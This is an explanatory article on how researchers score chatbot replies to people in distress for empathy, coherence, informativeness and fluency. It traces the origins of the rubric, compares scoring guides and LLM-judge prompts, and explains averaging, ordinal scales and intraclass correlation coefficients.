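# Rating AI Therapy Dialogue for Empathy, Coherence, Informativeness and Fluency

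## The four ratings and their origin

Raters use the four-criterion rubric to score a chatbot's replies to people who come to it with a problem. A rater reads the person's message and the chatbot's reply, then scores the reply from 1 to 5 on each of empathy, coherence, informativeness and fluency. The rater may be a psychologist or a crowdworker (a lay person who does short paid tasks online). Sometimes the rater is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, prompted to give the scores a human rater would give. This is called an LLM judge. Researchers use this rubric and similar ones mostly to argue that one system writes better replies than another.

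In this invented example, a user writes, "They passed me over for promotion again. I can't face going in tomorrow and I've hardly slept since Friday." The chatbot answers, "I'm so sorry, that must really hurt, especially when it has happened before. Is there a colleague you trust and could ring tonight?" A rater might give the reply 4 for empathy, because it acknowledges the hurt and the earlier rejection but not the lost sleep. Coherence might get a 5, since the reply answers this message and would suit few others. Informativeness might get a 2, because the reply makes only one suggestion, phrased as a question, and offers nothing about sleep or the job. Fluency might get a 5 for plain, grammatical English.

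Another rater could reasonably give 3 for empathy, or think the 2 is harsh because people in distress don't always want information. A counsellor would probably want to know how bad the dread and sleeplessness have become. The chatbot doesn't ask, and no criterion in the rubric lowers its score much for that.

### From everyday conversation to a four-part scale

The criteria come from research on chatbots for everyday conversation, and three papers set most of the wording. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues wrote the original questions in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018). Sabour, Zheng and Huang added informativeness in *CEM* (2021). Qian, Zhang and Liu put all four criteria on one scale in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation* (2023). The questions they asked raters are paraphrased below.

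| Criterion | Rashkin and colleagues | Sabour and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Did the replies show that the chatbot understood the speaker's feelings? | Which reply better understands the user's situation and has the more fitting emotion? | Does the reply show understanding of the user's feelings and experiences, and express it appropriately? |
| Coherence | Did the replies suit the conversation and stay on topic? (under the name "relevance") | Which reply hangs together better and is more relevant to the context? | Is the reply coherent, and relevant to the context? |
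| Informativeness | (no question) | Which reply conveys more information about the context? | Does the reply contain more valuable information? (under the name "informativity") |
| Fluency | Could you understand the replies, and did the language seem accurate? | (no question) | Is the reply readable? |

Rashkin and colleagues wanted a benchmark for whether a chatbot can respond to feelings in what they call "general conversation or chit-chat". They hired 810 crowdworkers in the United States to produce EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of 24,850 conversations. One worker, the speaker, took an emotion word from a list of 32 and described, in a sentence or so, a time they had felt that way. The speaker then talked about it with a second worker, the listener, who saw neither the word nor the description. Conversations averaged just over four messages of about 15 words each.

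The conversations cover a broad range of mostly mild situations. One speaker hears strange noises around the house at night, and another has finally got a promotion. The list of emotions includes terrified and devastated, but also proud, nostalgic, content and prepared. The listeners were crowdworkers instructed to be empathetic, and none of the participants was a client or a therapist.

Rashkin and colleagues then had chatbots play the listener and asked other crowdworkers to score the replies. Each chatbot received at least 100 ratings on each question. The scale's anchors, or written descriptions of its points, were "not at all" for 1, "somewhat" for 3 and "very much" for 5, with none for 2 or 4. Only the first of the three questions concerns feelings, and the other two would apply equally well to a chatbot with a different purpose, such as selling train tickets.

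*CoMAE* (2021), a paper on another empathetic chatbot, merged relevance into coherence by having raters choose the reply with better coherence "and higher relevance to the context". Sabour and colleagues kept the merged criterion and dropped fluency. They cared about information because chatbots trained on EmpatheticDialogues gave everyone the same stock sympathy. "Sorry to hear" was among the most common three-word strings in the training conversations, and a reply built from it fits almost any sad story. Rashkin and colleagues had already written at the end of their paper that a chatbot may have to balance empathy against staying on topic or providing information.

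Sabour and colleagues had raters pick the better of two replies (pairwise comparison) instead of scoring each reply from 1 to 5, because they thought raters would interpret the numbers too differently.

Over the next year, other groups combined these criteria differently. *CASE* (2022) used Sabour and colleagues' three criteria but defined the more coherent reply as the one that is "more fluent and context-related", which brought fluency back as part of coherence. *Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Sensitive Emotion Recognition and Sensible Knowledge Selection* (2022) used coherence, empathy and a separate fluency score on a 1-to-5 scale, and left out informativeness. Its empathy question also covered whether the chatbot gave suggestions, which in most other papers would fall under informativeness or helpfulness.

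Fluency and informativeness were by then common criteria for judging any machine-written text. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022), which is not about emotional support, scored both from 1 to 5 and defined a fully informative text as one with novel and diverse content that was enjoyable to read.

Qian, Zhang and Liu are usually cited for the complete set, but it is slightly older than their paper. Yushan Qian, the first author, had already used all four ratings with other co-authors in February 2023, in *Empathetic Response Generation via Emotion Cause Transition Graph*. In that study, crowdworkers rated replies to 100 EmpatheticDialogues conversations on the same scale with the same anchors, 1 for "not at all", 3 for "OK" and 5 for "very good". They also gave a yes-or-no rating for specificity. The later paper dropped specificity, wrote out the definitions in the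 table above, and had three annotators score replies to 100 conversations from the same dataset. ChatGPT scored higher than five older chatbots on all four criteria.

The definition of informativeness changed along the way. Sabour and colleagues defined the more informative reply as the one that said more about the user's own situation, while Qian and colleagues defined it as the one with more valuable information, which a rater could easily take to mean advice. In the invented example, the phrase "especially when it has happened before" would earn credit under Sabour's definition but probably not under Qian's, and the reverse is true of the suggestion to ring a colleague.

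The wording has kept changing since. In *Rational Sensibility* (2023), raters scored coherence, empathy and informativeness from 1 to 5, with continuity (how much the speaker would want to keep talking) in place of fluency. Coherence in that study meant how closely a reply matched the human reply in the dataset, not how well it fit the conversation. In July 2026, *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* separated relevance from coherence again, put fluency under coherence, and told evaluators not to prefer a reply just because it was longer. Two papers that both report a coherence score may therefore have measured different things, so a reader has to check the definitions before comparing the scores.

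### How the ratings reached counselling research

*Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) is the best overview of what happened next. Lee and colleagues reviewed 146 studies of dialogue systems for mental health, published from 2020 to May 2024, and found a wide range of measures with no standard among them. They left out studies of clinical effectiveness and user experience, so the review is about how builders test their own systems.

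They read 27 of the papers closely and listed the human ratings each one used. Fluency appears in 12, empathy in 8, relevance in 5, coherence in 4, helpfulness in 2, and informativeness and safety in 1 each. The count for informativeness is too low because the list omits Sabour and colleagues' human ratings and credits Qian and colleagues with a criterion called "identification" where their paper has informativity. Even with both corrections, informativeness is much rarer than fluency.

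The ratings most likely spread through the shared dataset. In seven of the ten most-cited papers in the review, the chatbots were trained on EmpatheticDialogues. Researchers who use this dataset will want to beat earlier chatbots trained on it, and the easiest way to show that they have is to repeat the earlier tests. As a result, papers presented as mental health research use questions that Rashkin and colleagues wrote for small talk.

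Emotional-support research also has its own dataset, ESConv, in which trained crowdworkers play supporters and talk with people about their problems. Studies built on it usually rate chatbots on how well they identify the problem, comfort the person and offer suggestions, often alongside fluency. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) still used identification, comforting and suggestion, plus an overall judgement, with three professional annotators ranking whole conversations. *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (2023) came closer to the four-criterion rubric. Its raters chatted with pairs of systems and picked the better one on fluency, informativeness, coherence and supportiveness. Supportiveness meant moving the user's emotions from negative to positive, so it concerns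 the chatbot's effect on the user, whereas empathy ratings describe the reply itself.

Exact matches for the four ratings are hard to find in counselling and therapy research. The nearest is *PsyProbe* (2026), a study of a chatbot that asks exploratory questions as a counsellor might. Participants rated it from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, naturalness, empathy and safety, a set the paper takes from general research on conversational agents. The certified counsellor who ran each session judged separately how well the chatbot had understood the client's core issue and how good its questions were. This split seems sensible, since lay users can tell whether a sentence reads naturally and the clinical judgement went to a clinician.

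Other studies keep part of the set and replace the rest. For *PsyQA* (2021), a collection of Chinese counselling answers, 15 graduate students in psychology or counselling rated fluency, coherence, relevance and helpfulness from one to three stars, but did not rate empathy. An LLM judge rated a support chatbot described in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) for empathy, effectiveness, professionalism, naturalness, relevance and fluency. *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026) kept empathy and informativeness and added guidance, safety, interpretation and helpfulness. *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (2025) used empathy, coherence, helpfulness and guidance, along with a questionnaire from psychotherapy research on the bond between client and counsellor.

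*EFT-CoT* (2026), on a system for emotion-focused therapy, used relevance, empathic depth, helpfulness and structural professionalism as its ratings. Giving advice too early is a fault under structural professionalism. This conflicts with informativeness as Qian and colleagues define it, because a reply that delays advice to explore the problem first will tend to seem uninformative to a rater counting valuable information.

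None of these eight emotional-support and counselling studies uses exactly the four criteria. Six rate coherence or relevance, five rate empathy under that name or as "empathic depth", four rate fluency, four rate helpfulness, two rate informativeness and two rate safety. Eight papers are too few to give proportions for the field, but they fit the review's picture of a loose set of ratings that researchers freely swap for others. Counselling researchers replace informativeness most often, usually with helpfulness.

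### Reliability and validity

Trust in such scores depends on two separate properties, reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same material agree. Validity is how well a score measures what people take it to measure.

A thermometer that reads 36.4, 36.4 and 36.5 °C on three tries with the same patient is reliable. If the patient's temperature is really 38.5 °C, those readings are consistent but not valid, and taking a hundred more will not help. If a thermometer jumps between 35 and 40 °C, no single reading from it can be trusted, whatever its average. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

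Three raters who all give the invented reply above a 4 for empathy are like the three matching readings. Their agreement doesn't show whether the user would have felt understood, let alone slept better or gone in to work. Each criterion also needs its own evidence, because outside raters can judge readability fairly easily from the text but have to guess at the user's reaction to judge empathy.

The four-criterion rubric is a convention that nobody designed as a clinical test. Rashkin and colleagues wrote their questions to rank conversation models. Qian and colleagues wrote that they followed earlier studies and tried to "choose as many metrics as possible". None of the three founding papers compared its scores with how people in distress felt or how they were doing afterwards. The convention lets researchers rate chatbots in different papers on the same questions, but it provides no evidence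 about therapy.

Some researchers think the questions are weak even for their original purpose. In *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems*, Raamkumar and Loh (2024) observe that later studies kept reusing the three EmpatheticDialogues questions, and argue that these are too simple to capture the quality of empathy in a conversation. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared four sets of questions and found that experts agreed least on the EmpatheticDialogues set.

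*A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where raters could agree with one another and their ratings still mislead. A program might answer every cheerful message with "I'm happy to hear that" and every sad one with "I'm sorry to hear that." If each rater sees a single exchange, as in the evaluations of most of the 21 systems the paper surveyed, every rater will find the reply empathetic, relevant and fluent, and nobody will notice that the program has only two replies. An informativeness rating would probably catch some of this, since a stock phrase carries little content, which is a fair argument for having the fourth criterion. Many of the real systems the paper examined also gave the same reply to different messages.

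## How scoring guides define each point on the scale

The meaning of a score, such as a 4 for empathy, depends on the scoring guide that researchers give their raters. The guide defines each criterion and usually describes what some or all of the five points mean. Most guides are in appendices, where they are easy to miss, and they differ enough that the same reply can earn a 5 under one guide and a 3 under another.

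### Four ways to anchor the scale

The quickest method is to write one set of anchors and use it for every criterion. In *Rational Sensibility*, a 1 means that the reply completely fails to meet the requirement, a 2 that it generally meets it with some shortcomings, a 3 that it meets it, a 4 that it has some further merit, and a 5 that it exceeds expectations. These steps are uneven, because four of the five scores are for replies that are at least roughly adequate. A reply that half understands the user falls between a 1 and a 2, so it has no obvious score.

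Generic anchors also leave each rater to decide what to expect. Three evaluators gave Lamb, the chatbot introduced in that paper, an average of 4.78 for informativeness, so most of its replies must have exceeded expectations. Yet in one of the paper's showcase conversations, a speaker is upset by an article about a newborn who died because her parents rejected medicine, and Lamb answers, "That is so sad. I am sorry you had to go through that," although the speaker had only read about it. The raters' expectations may have been low, since an older chatbot answered the same speaker by hoping they could "find a way to get a new one".

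*E-CORE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines separate anchors for fluency, relevance and empathy, but only at 1, 3 and 5. For fluency, a 5 is human-like, grammatical and very easy to understand. A 3 has a few grammar errors that don't make it hard to understand, and a 1 has many and is hard to follow. Raters choose 2 or 4 when they hesitate between the points on either side. This gives them more guidance than Rashkin and colleagues, who left 2 and 4 blank, but a 4 can mean either that the reply is slightly worse than a 5 or that the rater couldn't decide.

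Two papers describe what the chatbot does at every point on the scale. In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions for an LLM judge whose scores they used to train a chatbot. Under their "information quality" criterion, a 5 is accurate, specific guidance that the person can act on, a 3 is safe but generic, and a 1 is inaccurate or unsafe. In *EmoHarbor*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026) wrote shorter descriptions for ten criteria. For example, a reply scores 2 for empathy if it is polite but misses the core of the emotion.

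Behavioural anchors seem a clear improvement because they give raters something to look for in the text, but each one combines several conditions. To earn a 5 for empathy from Zou and colleagues' judge, a reply has to recognise both stated and implied emotions, reflect the source of the distress, and stay warm and non-judgemental. A rater who finds only two of the three has to improvise a score.

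Some clinical questionnaires avoid this by asking about things a person can count, which is harder to do for empathy. The PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire, scores each of nine symptoms from 0 to 3 by how often it has occurred in the past two weeks: not at all, several days, more than half the days, or nearly every day. For *DiagESC*, Seo and Lee (2024) had three psychologists assign these scores from what the user said in synthetic conversations, and kept the most common score.

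The fourth method is the score cap, which limits a reply's score if it has a particular fault, however good the rest of the reply is. *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the EmoHarbor team, uses caps in the prompts for its LLM judge. A reply that contradicts something said earlier can't score above 2 for coherence, and one that ignores an important clue can't score above 3.

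The strictest cap applies to a separate "overall" score, which drops to 1 if the reply encourages harm, gives unqualified medical or legal advice, or gets facts wrong. Without a cap, high scores for other qualities can make up for dangerous advice. For example, a reply with 5 each for coherence, fluency and informativeness and 1 for safety still averages 4. The cap doesn't change the other scores, so the same reply could still get a 5 for coherence.

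Caps can also penalise a reply for going against the designer's preferences. In the same prompt, any reply longer than two sentences or 40 words gets at most 2 overall. The invented reply about the missed promotion is just within the limit, at two sentences and 23 words. If the chatbot added a third sentence asking about the lost sleep, which a counsellor would probably welcome, the reply could score no higher than one telling the user not to feel that way.

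Ye and colleagues write some score caps as "max 2" and others as "-2 cap". A judge could read "-2 cap" as a deduction of two points and give an otherwise perfect reply that contradicts an earlier statement a 3 instead of a 2. The prompts also describe a scale from 1 to 5 but ask for a score from 0 to 5.

### One name, several meanings

Wording differs well beyond the anchors, and not only in work on emotional support. Howcroft and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers on machine-written text and found more than 200 terms for the qualities that raters had judged. Sometimes a single term also covers several qualities.

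Coherence is the clearest case. In another of Lamb's conversations, a speaker is lonely because all their friends live abroad. The listener suggests joining a club, and the speaker says they have been thinking of joining a group for local mothers. Lamb calls this a good idea and then suggests joining a club, which the listener has already proposed. The human listener in the dataset also began by calling it a good idea. *Rational Sensibility* defines coherence as similarity to the human reply, so Lamb's answer should score fairly well. Ye and colleagues' 2025 prompt defines coherence as fit with the conversation and caps the score at 2 for replies that repeat a topic the speakers have already settled.

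*ENPMR-Bench* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether chatbots bring up the right memories of a user, gives coherence a third meaning. Its evaluation prompt defines coherence as logical consistency, clear structure and smooth flow, with a 5 for a well-structured reply whose reasoning is sound. The definition doesn't mention the user's message, so a well-organized answer to the wrong problem could score well. In the paper's table comparing four LLMs, the corresponding column is fluency, defined as smooth and natural expression. The nearest criterion to coherence in *EmoHarbor* is consistency, which means that the chatbot doesn't contradict itself or change its attitude during the conversation.

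Informativeness varies at least as much:

- **Amount.** In *Rational Sensibility* it is the richness of the information in the reply.
- **Usefulness.** On the form that Ye and colleagues gave to human raters in 2025, it is clear, useful information that helps solve the user's problem or eases their emotions.
- **Memory.** In *ENPMR-Bench* it is how well the chatbot uses what it remembers about the user, and a 5 matches a human counsellor.

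A definition of informativeness based on new information can conflict with one based on the use of memory. In one *ENPMR-Bench* conversation, a chef is worried about his blood pressure. The model reply reminds him that he once changed his restaurant's menu for health reasons, and that everyone's health improved. He already knows this, so the reply contains almost no new information, but it fits the memory definition. Consistent with that definition, informativeness scores rose by 0.41 to 0.72 points when four LLMs were given the correct memory instead of choosing one themselves. Empathy scores rose by 0.32 to 0.72, possibly in part because the prompt's definition of empathy also mentions personalised memory.

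Criteria overlap in other guides too. In the 2025 prompt from Ye and colleagues, a 4 for informativeness requires relevant resources "with emotional validation". Excellent advice in a neutral tone would therefore lose points for informativeness for lacking what most raters would call empathy. Invalid or dangerous suggestions get a 1, which is a judgement about safety. In *E-CORE*, Fu and colleagues describe relevance as a measure of both informativeness and relevance, but their anchors mention only how closely the reply relates to the conversation.

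Scoring guides for fluency have shifted from grammar towards sounding human. A stiff but correct reply that reads like a leaflet would probably get a 4 or 5 under the *E-CORE* anchors, because the faults they list are grammar errors. *EmoHarbor* gives a "fluent but stiff" reply a 3 for human-likeness, and Zou and colleagues give a 3 for naturalness to coherent replies that sound like a textbook. The change makes sense, because current LLMs rarely make grammar mistakes and a scale based on them would give nearly everything a 5. But fluency scores from 2023 and naturalness scores from 2026 aren't comparable as a result.

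### Two replies under two empathy guides

The two guides below both score empathy from 1 to 5. The anchors are paraphrased.

| Score | *E-CORE*, by Fu and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rich in emotional expression that fits the conversation perfectly | Recognises stated and implied emotions, reflects the source of distress, stays warm and non-judgemental |
| 4 | Rater hesitates between 3 and 5 | Identifies and validates the main emotion and clearly takes the person's perspective |
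| 3 | Some emotional expression, which fits to some extent | Acknowledges the emotion, but generically or with little connection to the situation |
| 2 | Rater hesitates between 1 and 3 | Misreads or overlooks the emotional need, or puts factual advice first |
| 1 | No emotional expression, or emotion that doesn't fit | Cold, judgemental or dismissive |

Suppose the user who lost out on the promotion and has hardly slept since Friday gets this reply: "Oh no, I'm so sorry! That's heartbreaking, and I feel awful for you." Under the *E-CORE* guide this is close to a 5, because nearly every word expresses emotion and sorrow is the right emotion. Under Zou and colleagues' guide it is a 3, because the same words would suit a bereavement or a lost dog.

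A second chatbot writes, "Passed over again, and hardly any sleep since Friday. It makes sense that tomorrow feels like too much." A rater using Zou and colleagues' guide would give this a 4 or 5, because the reply names the source of the distress, acknowledges the dread of going in and treats it as reasonable. But the reply expresses little emotion of its own, so a rater using the *E-CORE* anchors might well give it a 3.

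Other raters' scores could differ from any of these by a point. Even so, the first chatbot scores higher under one guide and the second under the other, and both papers would report the result as empathy. The guides differ on whether empathy means showing feeling or showing understanding. Neither is obviously wrong, though the second guide seems closer to what a counsellor would mean by the word.

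Under the 2025 prompt from Ye and colleagues, the first reply could reasonably get a 1, 2 or 3. The prompt's anchors give a 3 to "boilerplate" empathy, but its caps limit a reply that overuses clichés to 2 and one that uses empathy as filler to 1.

### Who rates, and what they see

Even with identical anchors, scores depend on how researchers set up the rating, starting with whether they score single replies or whole conversations. Zou and colleagues needed a signal for each step of training, so their LLM judge scored only the latest reply and used the earlier turns as context. For the final evaluation, five annotators with training or experience in counselling compared pairs of single replies and pairs of complete conversations. For the complete conversations, they answered different questions about whether the chatbot's strategies followed a sensible order, whether the user's mood improved,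 whether advice came at the right time, and which conversation carried less risk of harm.

A rater can't answer most of those questions from one reply. Repetition is also hard to see in a single reply, as with the program that has only two stock answers. In *EmoHarbor*, the scores for avoiding redundancy fell as conversations went on. But a score for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies raised or lowered it, and one bad reply among fifteen may barely affect it.

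Researchers also choose whether the rater is an observer or the person seeking support. *EmoHarbor* shows why this matters with the reply "Don't be too hard on yourself" after a failed presentation. A perfectionist might feel that it belittles their sense of responsibility, and someone more resilient might find it encouraging, but an observer sees only a kind sentence. Ye and colleagues had 50 undergraduates chat with the systems and answer questions about "your emotions", but instructed their LLM judge to act as an expert evaluator, so the students and the LLM were answering different questions.

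*EmoHarbor* also tests how much the viewpoint matters by comparing LLM judges' scores with those of people who had held the conversations. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Four judges reached correlations of 0.20 to 0.38 on how well the chatbot had resolved the problem when they saw only the text of the conversation. Adding the user's profile and a simulated record of their inner state raised this to 0.42 to 0.57. Correlations for empathy rose for three judges but not for GPT-4, and those for consistency, which an outsider can check in the text, hardly changed.

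Having users do the rating has its own limits. *EmoHarbor* selected 50 participants from more than 600 applicants, requiring that each have a personal problem to discuss and be psychologically stable. The stability requirement is sensible, but it means the scores come from people who were not in crisis.

Some prompt instructions concern how strictly to score more than what each score means. *ENPMR-Bench* tells the judge not to give high scores to merely acceptable replies. *EmoHarbor* tells the judge not to be lenient or neutral and adds that the ratings will feed into product decisions. These instructions probably lower the scores without changing any definition, which is another reason not to compare a 3.8 in one paper with a 4.2 in another.

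Blinding hides which system wrote a reply, so that raters can't favour the one they expect or want to win. Random order spreads out the effects of tiredness and of seeing a good reply just after a terrible one. *EmoHarbor* participants talked to five models blind and in random order, and Zou and colleagues hid the systems' identities and shuffled each pair. Even so, raters can often guess which reply came from a large model and which from an older chatbot, because the older one writes a single short sentence. Zou and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting every candidate reply to 25 words during training.

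The number of replies determines how small a difference a study can detect. If a system's scores typically vary by about a point from reply to reply, its average over 100 replies is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction (1 divided by the square root of 100). Over 1,000 replies, the uncertainty is about 0.03. Raters scored 100 conversations for *E-CORE* and 1,000 for *Rational Sensibility*. In *E-CORE*, the fluency averages of all eight systems fell between 3.76 and 3.94, so we can learn very little from the order of neighbouring systems. Researchers need more raters, rather than more replies, to correct for a rater's personal habits, such as treating 3 as the default. Studies commonly use three raters, and Zou and colleagues used five.

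Training raters brings their readings of the anchors closer together. The *EmoHarbor* participants reviewed sample dialogues and studied the guidelines before starting, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards to remove anyone who hadn't taken the task seriously. This left 183 of a possible 250 conversations (50 people with five models each). But raters who have learned that stock phrases deserve a 3 will agree about them whether or not the users minded them.

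Finally, raters may score all the criteria together or one at a time. The 2025 form from Ye and colleagues showed users all seven criteria at once, while their LLM judge got a separate prompt for each. Scoring together is faster, but it invites a halo effect, in which the rater's overall impression affects every score. Someone who liked the chatbot may give it a 4 on every criterion. Separate prompts hide the other scores, but they can't separate criteria whose anchors overlap, such as when a high score for informativeness requires emotional validation.

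## Combining ratings and measuring agreement

If three raters score 100 replies from a chatbot on all four criteria, they produce 1,200 numbers. Papers usually reduce these to four averages, and sometimes to one. Each step of averaging loses information, so readers need a separate measure of how much the raters agreed before trusting the result.

### Averaging over raters, replies and criteria

Averaging over raters cancels some of their personal habits, but it also hides how much they disagreed. A reply rated 2, 3 and 5 for empathy has the same average, 3.3, as one rated 3, 3 and 4, though the second average is better evidence because the raters agreed more closely.

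Averaging over replies makes a chatbot's score more precise but hides the worst replies, which anyone choosing a chatbot for people in distress would want to know about.

If every rater scores every reply on every criterion, researchers can average the scores in any order and get the same final number. When ratings are missing, the order can affect the result. If a lenient rater scores most of one chatbot's replies and few of another's, the first chatbot can get a higher average even if its replies are no better.

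Averaging over criteria is harder to justify, because it adds up different qualities. Suppose one reply scores 2 for empathy, 5 for coherence, 4 for informativeness and 5 for fluency, and another scores 4 on everything. The table shows four ways to turn these scores into a single result.

| Rule | Reply scoring 2, 5, 4, 5 | Reply scoring 4, 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Empathy 40%, the others 20% each | 3.6 | 4.0 |
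| Empathy 10%, the others 30% each | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| At least 3 on every criterion | Fails | Passes |

Giving the ratings equal weight implies that an extra point for fluency makes up for a lost point of empathy, a judgment few counsellors would accept.

Equal weights also don't give the criteria equal influence, because a criterion on which every chatbot scores about the same has little effect on their order. For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) had experts with psychiatric training rate replies from nine LLMs to 1,000 counselling messages, then averaged seven criteria with equal weights. The LLMs' scores ranged from 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance and from 4.46 to 4.96 for safety. The range for guidance was nearly three times as wide, so guidance could affect the ranking more than safety, although both had the same weight.

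The problem in the table occurred with two of the nine LLMs in that study. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 4.18 and DeepSeek-Qwen-7B averaged 4.16, but the experts rated the DeepSeek model 0.43 points higher for empathy and Haiku slightly higher on all six other criteria.

Researchers can choose weights that reflect what they care about, but they have to justify them. The table shows that a different choice can easily reverse the ranking. It helps to fix the weights before seeing any scores and to check whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights.

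A minimum threshold does the same job as the score caps in some LLM judges' prompts. Its weakness is the opposite of an average's, because a reply that barely passes counts the same as an excellent one. The result also depends heavily on whether a rater chose 2 or 3.

Reporting each criterion separately avoids both problems but does not produce a single winner. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported criteria separately and used a majority vote on safety to evaluate chatbot answers to patients' questions about diabetic kidney disease. Five clinicians classed each of 252 answers as safe or potentially unsafe, and at least three had to agree for the label to stand. They scored accuracy and empathy separately from 1 to 5, and fluent writing could not make up for weak clinical content.

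Gemini had the highest median score for empathy, 4.6 against ChatGPT's 4.0. ChatGPT led on accuracy, 4.8 against Gemini's 4.0. Averaging the two criteria would give 4.4 for ChatGPT and 4.3 for Gemini, which hides how much their strengths differ. DeepSeek had the lowest median for empathy and the second-highest share of safe answers, though the differences in safety were small enough to be due to chance.

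### Are the steps from 1 to 5 equal?

All these averages treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but the rating process doesn't guarantee this. Raters only put replies in order, so statisticians call such scores ordinal.

The assumption that the steps between scores are equal can decide which chatbot wins. If one chatbot's replies score 4, 4, 4 and 4, and another's score 5, 5, 3 and 2, the first has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.75. But if the step from 4 to 5 is twice as large as the others, a 5 is worth 6, and the second chatbot wins by 4.25 to 4.0.

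Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) write in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that a mean of ordinal scores is not meaningful, and that researchers should report only the median and the most common score. Badawi and colleagues are more permissive and treat ratings on scales of five or more points as continuous measurements. Many studies mix the two approaches. Yu and colleagues, for example, averaged the five clinicians' scores for each answer, then used medians and rank-based tests to compare chatbots.

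A drawback of the strict position is that when most scores are 4 or 5, systems that raters score differently often have the same median. Four of the six kidney-disease chatbots, for example, had a median empathy score of 4.0.

An ordinal mixed model keeps the order of the scores without assuming equal steps. It assumes that each reply has a position on a hidden continuous scale, which four cut points divide into the five scores. The model estimates the cut points from the data. It is "mixed" because, besides the difference between chatbots, it estimates how lenient each rater is and how good each reply is. In its usual form:

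P(score ≤ c) = F(cut point c − chatbot effect − reply effect − rater effect)

Here F is the S-shaped logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. If the highest cut point is at 2, an average reply from a chatbot at position 0, scored by an average rater, has a 12% chance of a 5. For a chatbot at position 1, the chance is 27%.

This model suits the data better than an average does, but its results are harder to read. Most people will find "4.2 against 3.9" easier to understand than "one unit better on the hidden scale". The model also usually assumes that all raters use the same cut points, which is doubtful if one rater never gives a 5. When the difference between chatbots is large, the average and the model will nearly always rank them in the same order, but researchers should run both if the difference is only 0.1 or 0.2.

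### The intraclass correlation coefficient

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. Reliability is the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the error variance. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates this with invented measurements of how far a joint in the spine bends. The true variance is 9.6 and the error variance is 12.8, so the reliability is 9.6 / 22.4, or 0.43.

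Rating error comes partly from leniency, a rater's tendency to score everything higher or lower than others do, and partly from everything else, such as a rater's particular dislike of one reply. Consistency, written ICC(C,1), excludes leniency and measures only how closely raters agree on the order of the replies and the gaps between them. Absolute agreement, written ICC(A,1), counts leniency as error. The 1 means that the coefficient describes a single rater's scores.

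ICC(C,1) = reply variance / (reply variance + remaining variance)

ICC(A,1) = reply variance / (reply variance + leniency variance + remaining variance)

To estimate these from data, researchers put the scores in a grid with a row for each of the n replies and a column for each of the k raters. They then calculate three mean squares:

- MSR, for rows, is k times the sum of squared gaps between each reply's average and the overall average, divided by n − 1.
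- MSC, for columns, is n times the sum of squared gaps between each rater's average and the overall average, divided by k − 1.
- MSE, for error, is the sum of squares that rows and columns leave unexplained, divided by (n − 1)(k − 1).

The two coefficients are then:

ICC(C,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

ICC(A,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + (k / n) × (MSC − MSE))

Suppose rater A gives five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 for empathy, and rater B gives the same replies 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The replies' averages are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 4.5, and the overall average is 3.3. Their squared differences from the overall average add up to 6.8, so MSR is 2 × 6.8 / 4 = 3.4. The raters' averages are 2.8 and 3.8, so MSC is 5 × (0.25 + 0.25) / 1 = 2.5. B is always one point above A, so there is no residual variation and MSE is 0. Consistency is therefore 3.4 / 3.4 = 1.00. Absolute agreement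 is 3.4 / (3.4 + 0.4 × 2.5) = 3.4 / 4.4, about 0.77.

The right coefficient depends on how researchers will use the scores. If both raters score every reply from every chatbot, B's leniency raises all the chatbots' scores equally, so a consistency coefficient is enough. It is not enough if replies need at least 4 to pass, because A passes two of the five replies and B passes three. It is also not enough if A scores one chatbot and B another, because B's chatbot would score a point higher even if the two were equally good.

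In studies with crowdworkers, each worker often scores only some of the replies. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark show that part of the variance from differences in rater leniency then counts as error, even when researchers only want to rank the replies. That part grows as the sets of raters for different replies overlap less. If no two replies share a rater, the coefficients for consistency and absolute agreement are equal.

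Papers also use an older numbering from *Intraclass correlations* (1979), by Shrout and Fleiss. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement for one rater, and ICC(3,1) measures consistency for one rater. The first number also indicates whether the raters are a sample from a larger pool ("random") or the only raters of interest ("fixed"). According to ten Hove and colleagues, raters are almost never fixed, because readers want to know whether other raters would have given similar scores. This seems right for chatbot studies, where readers aren't interested in the particular crowdworkers who did the rating.

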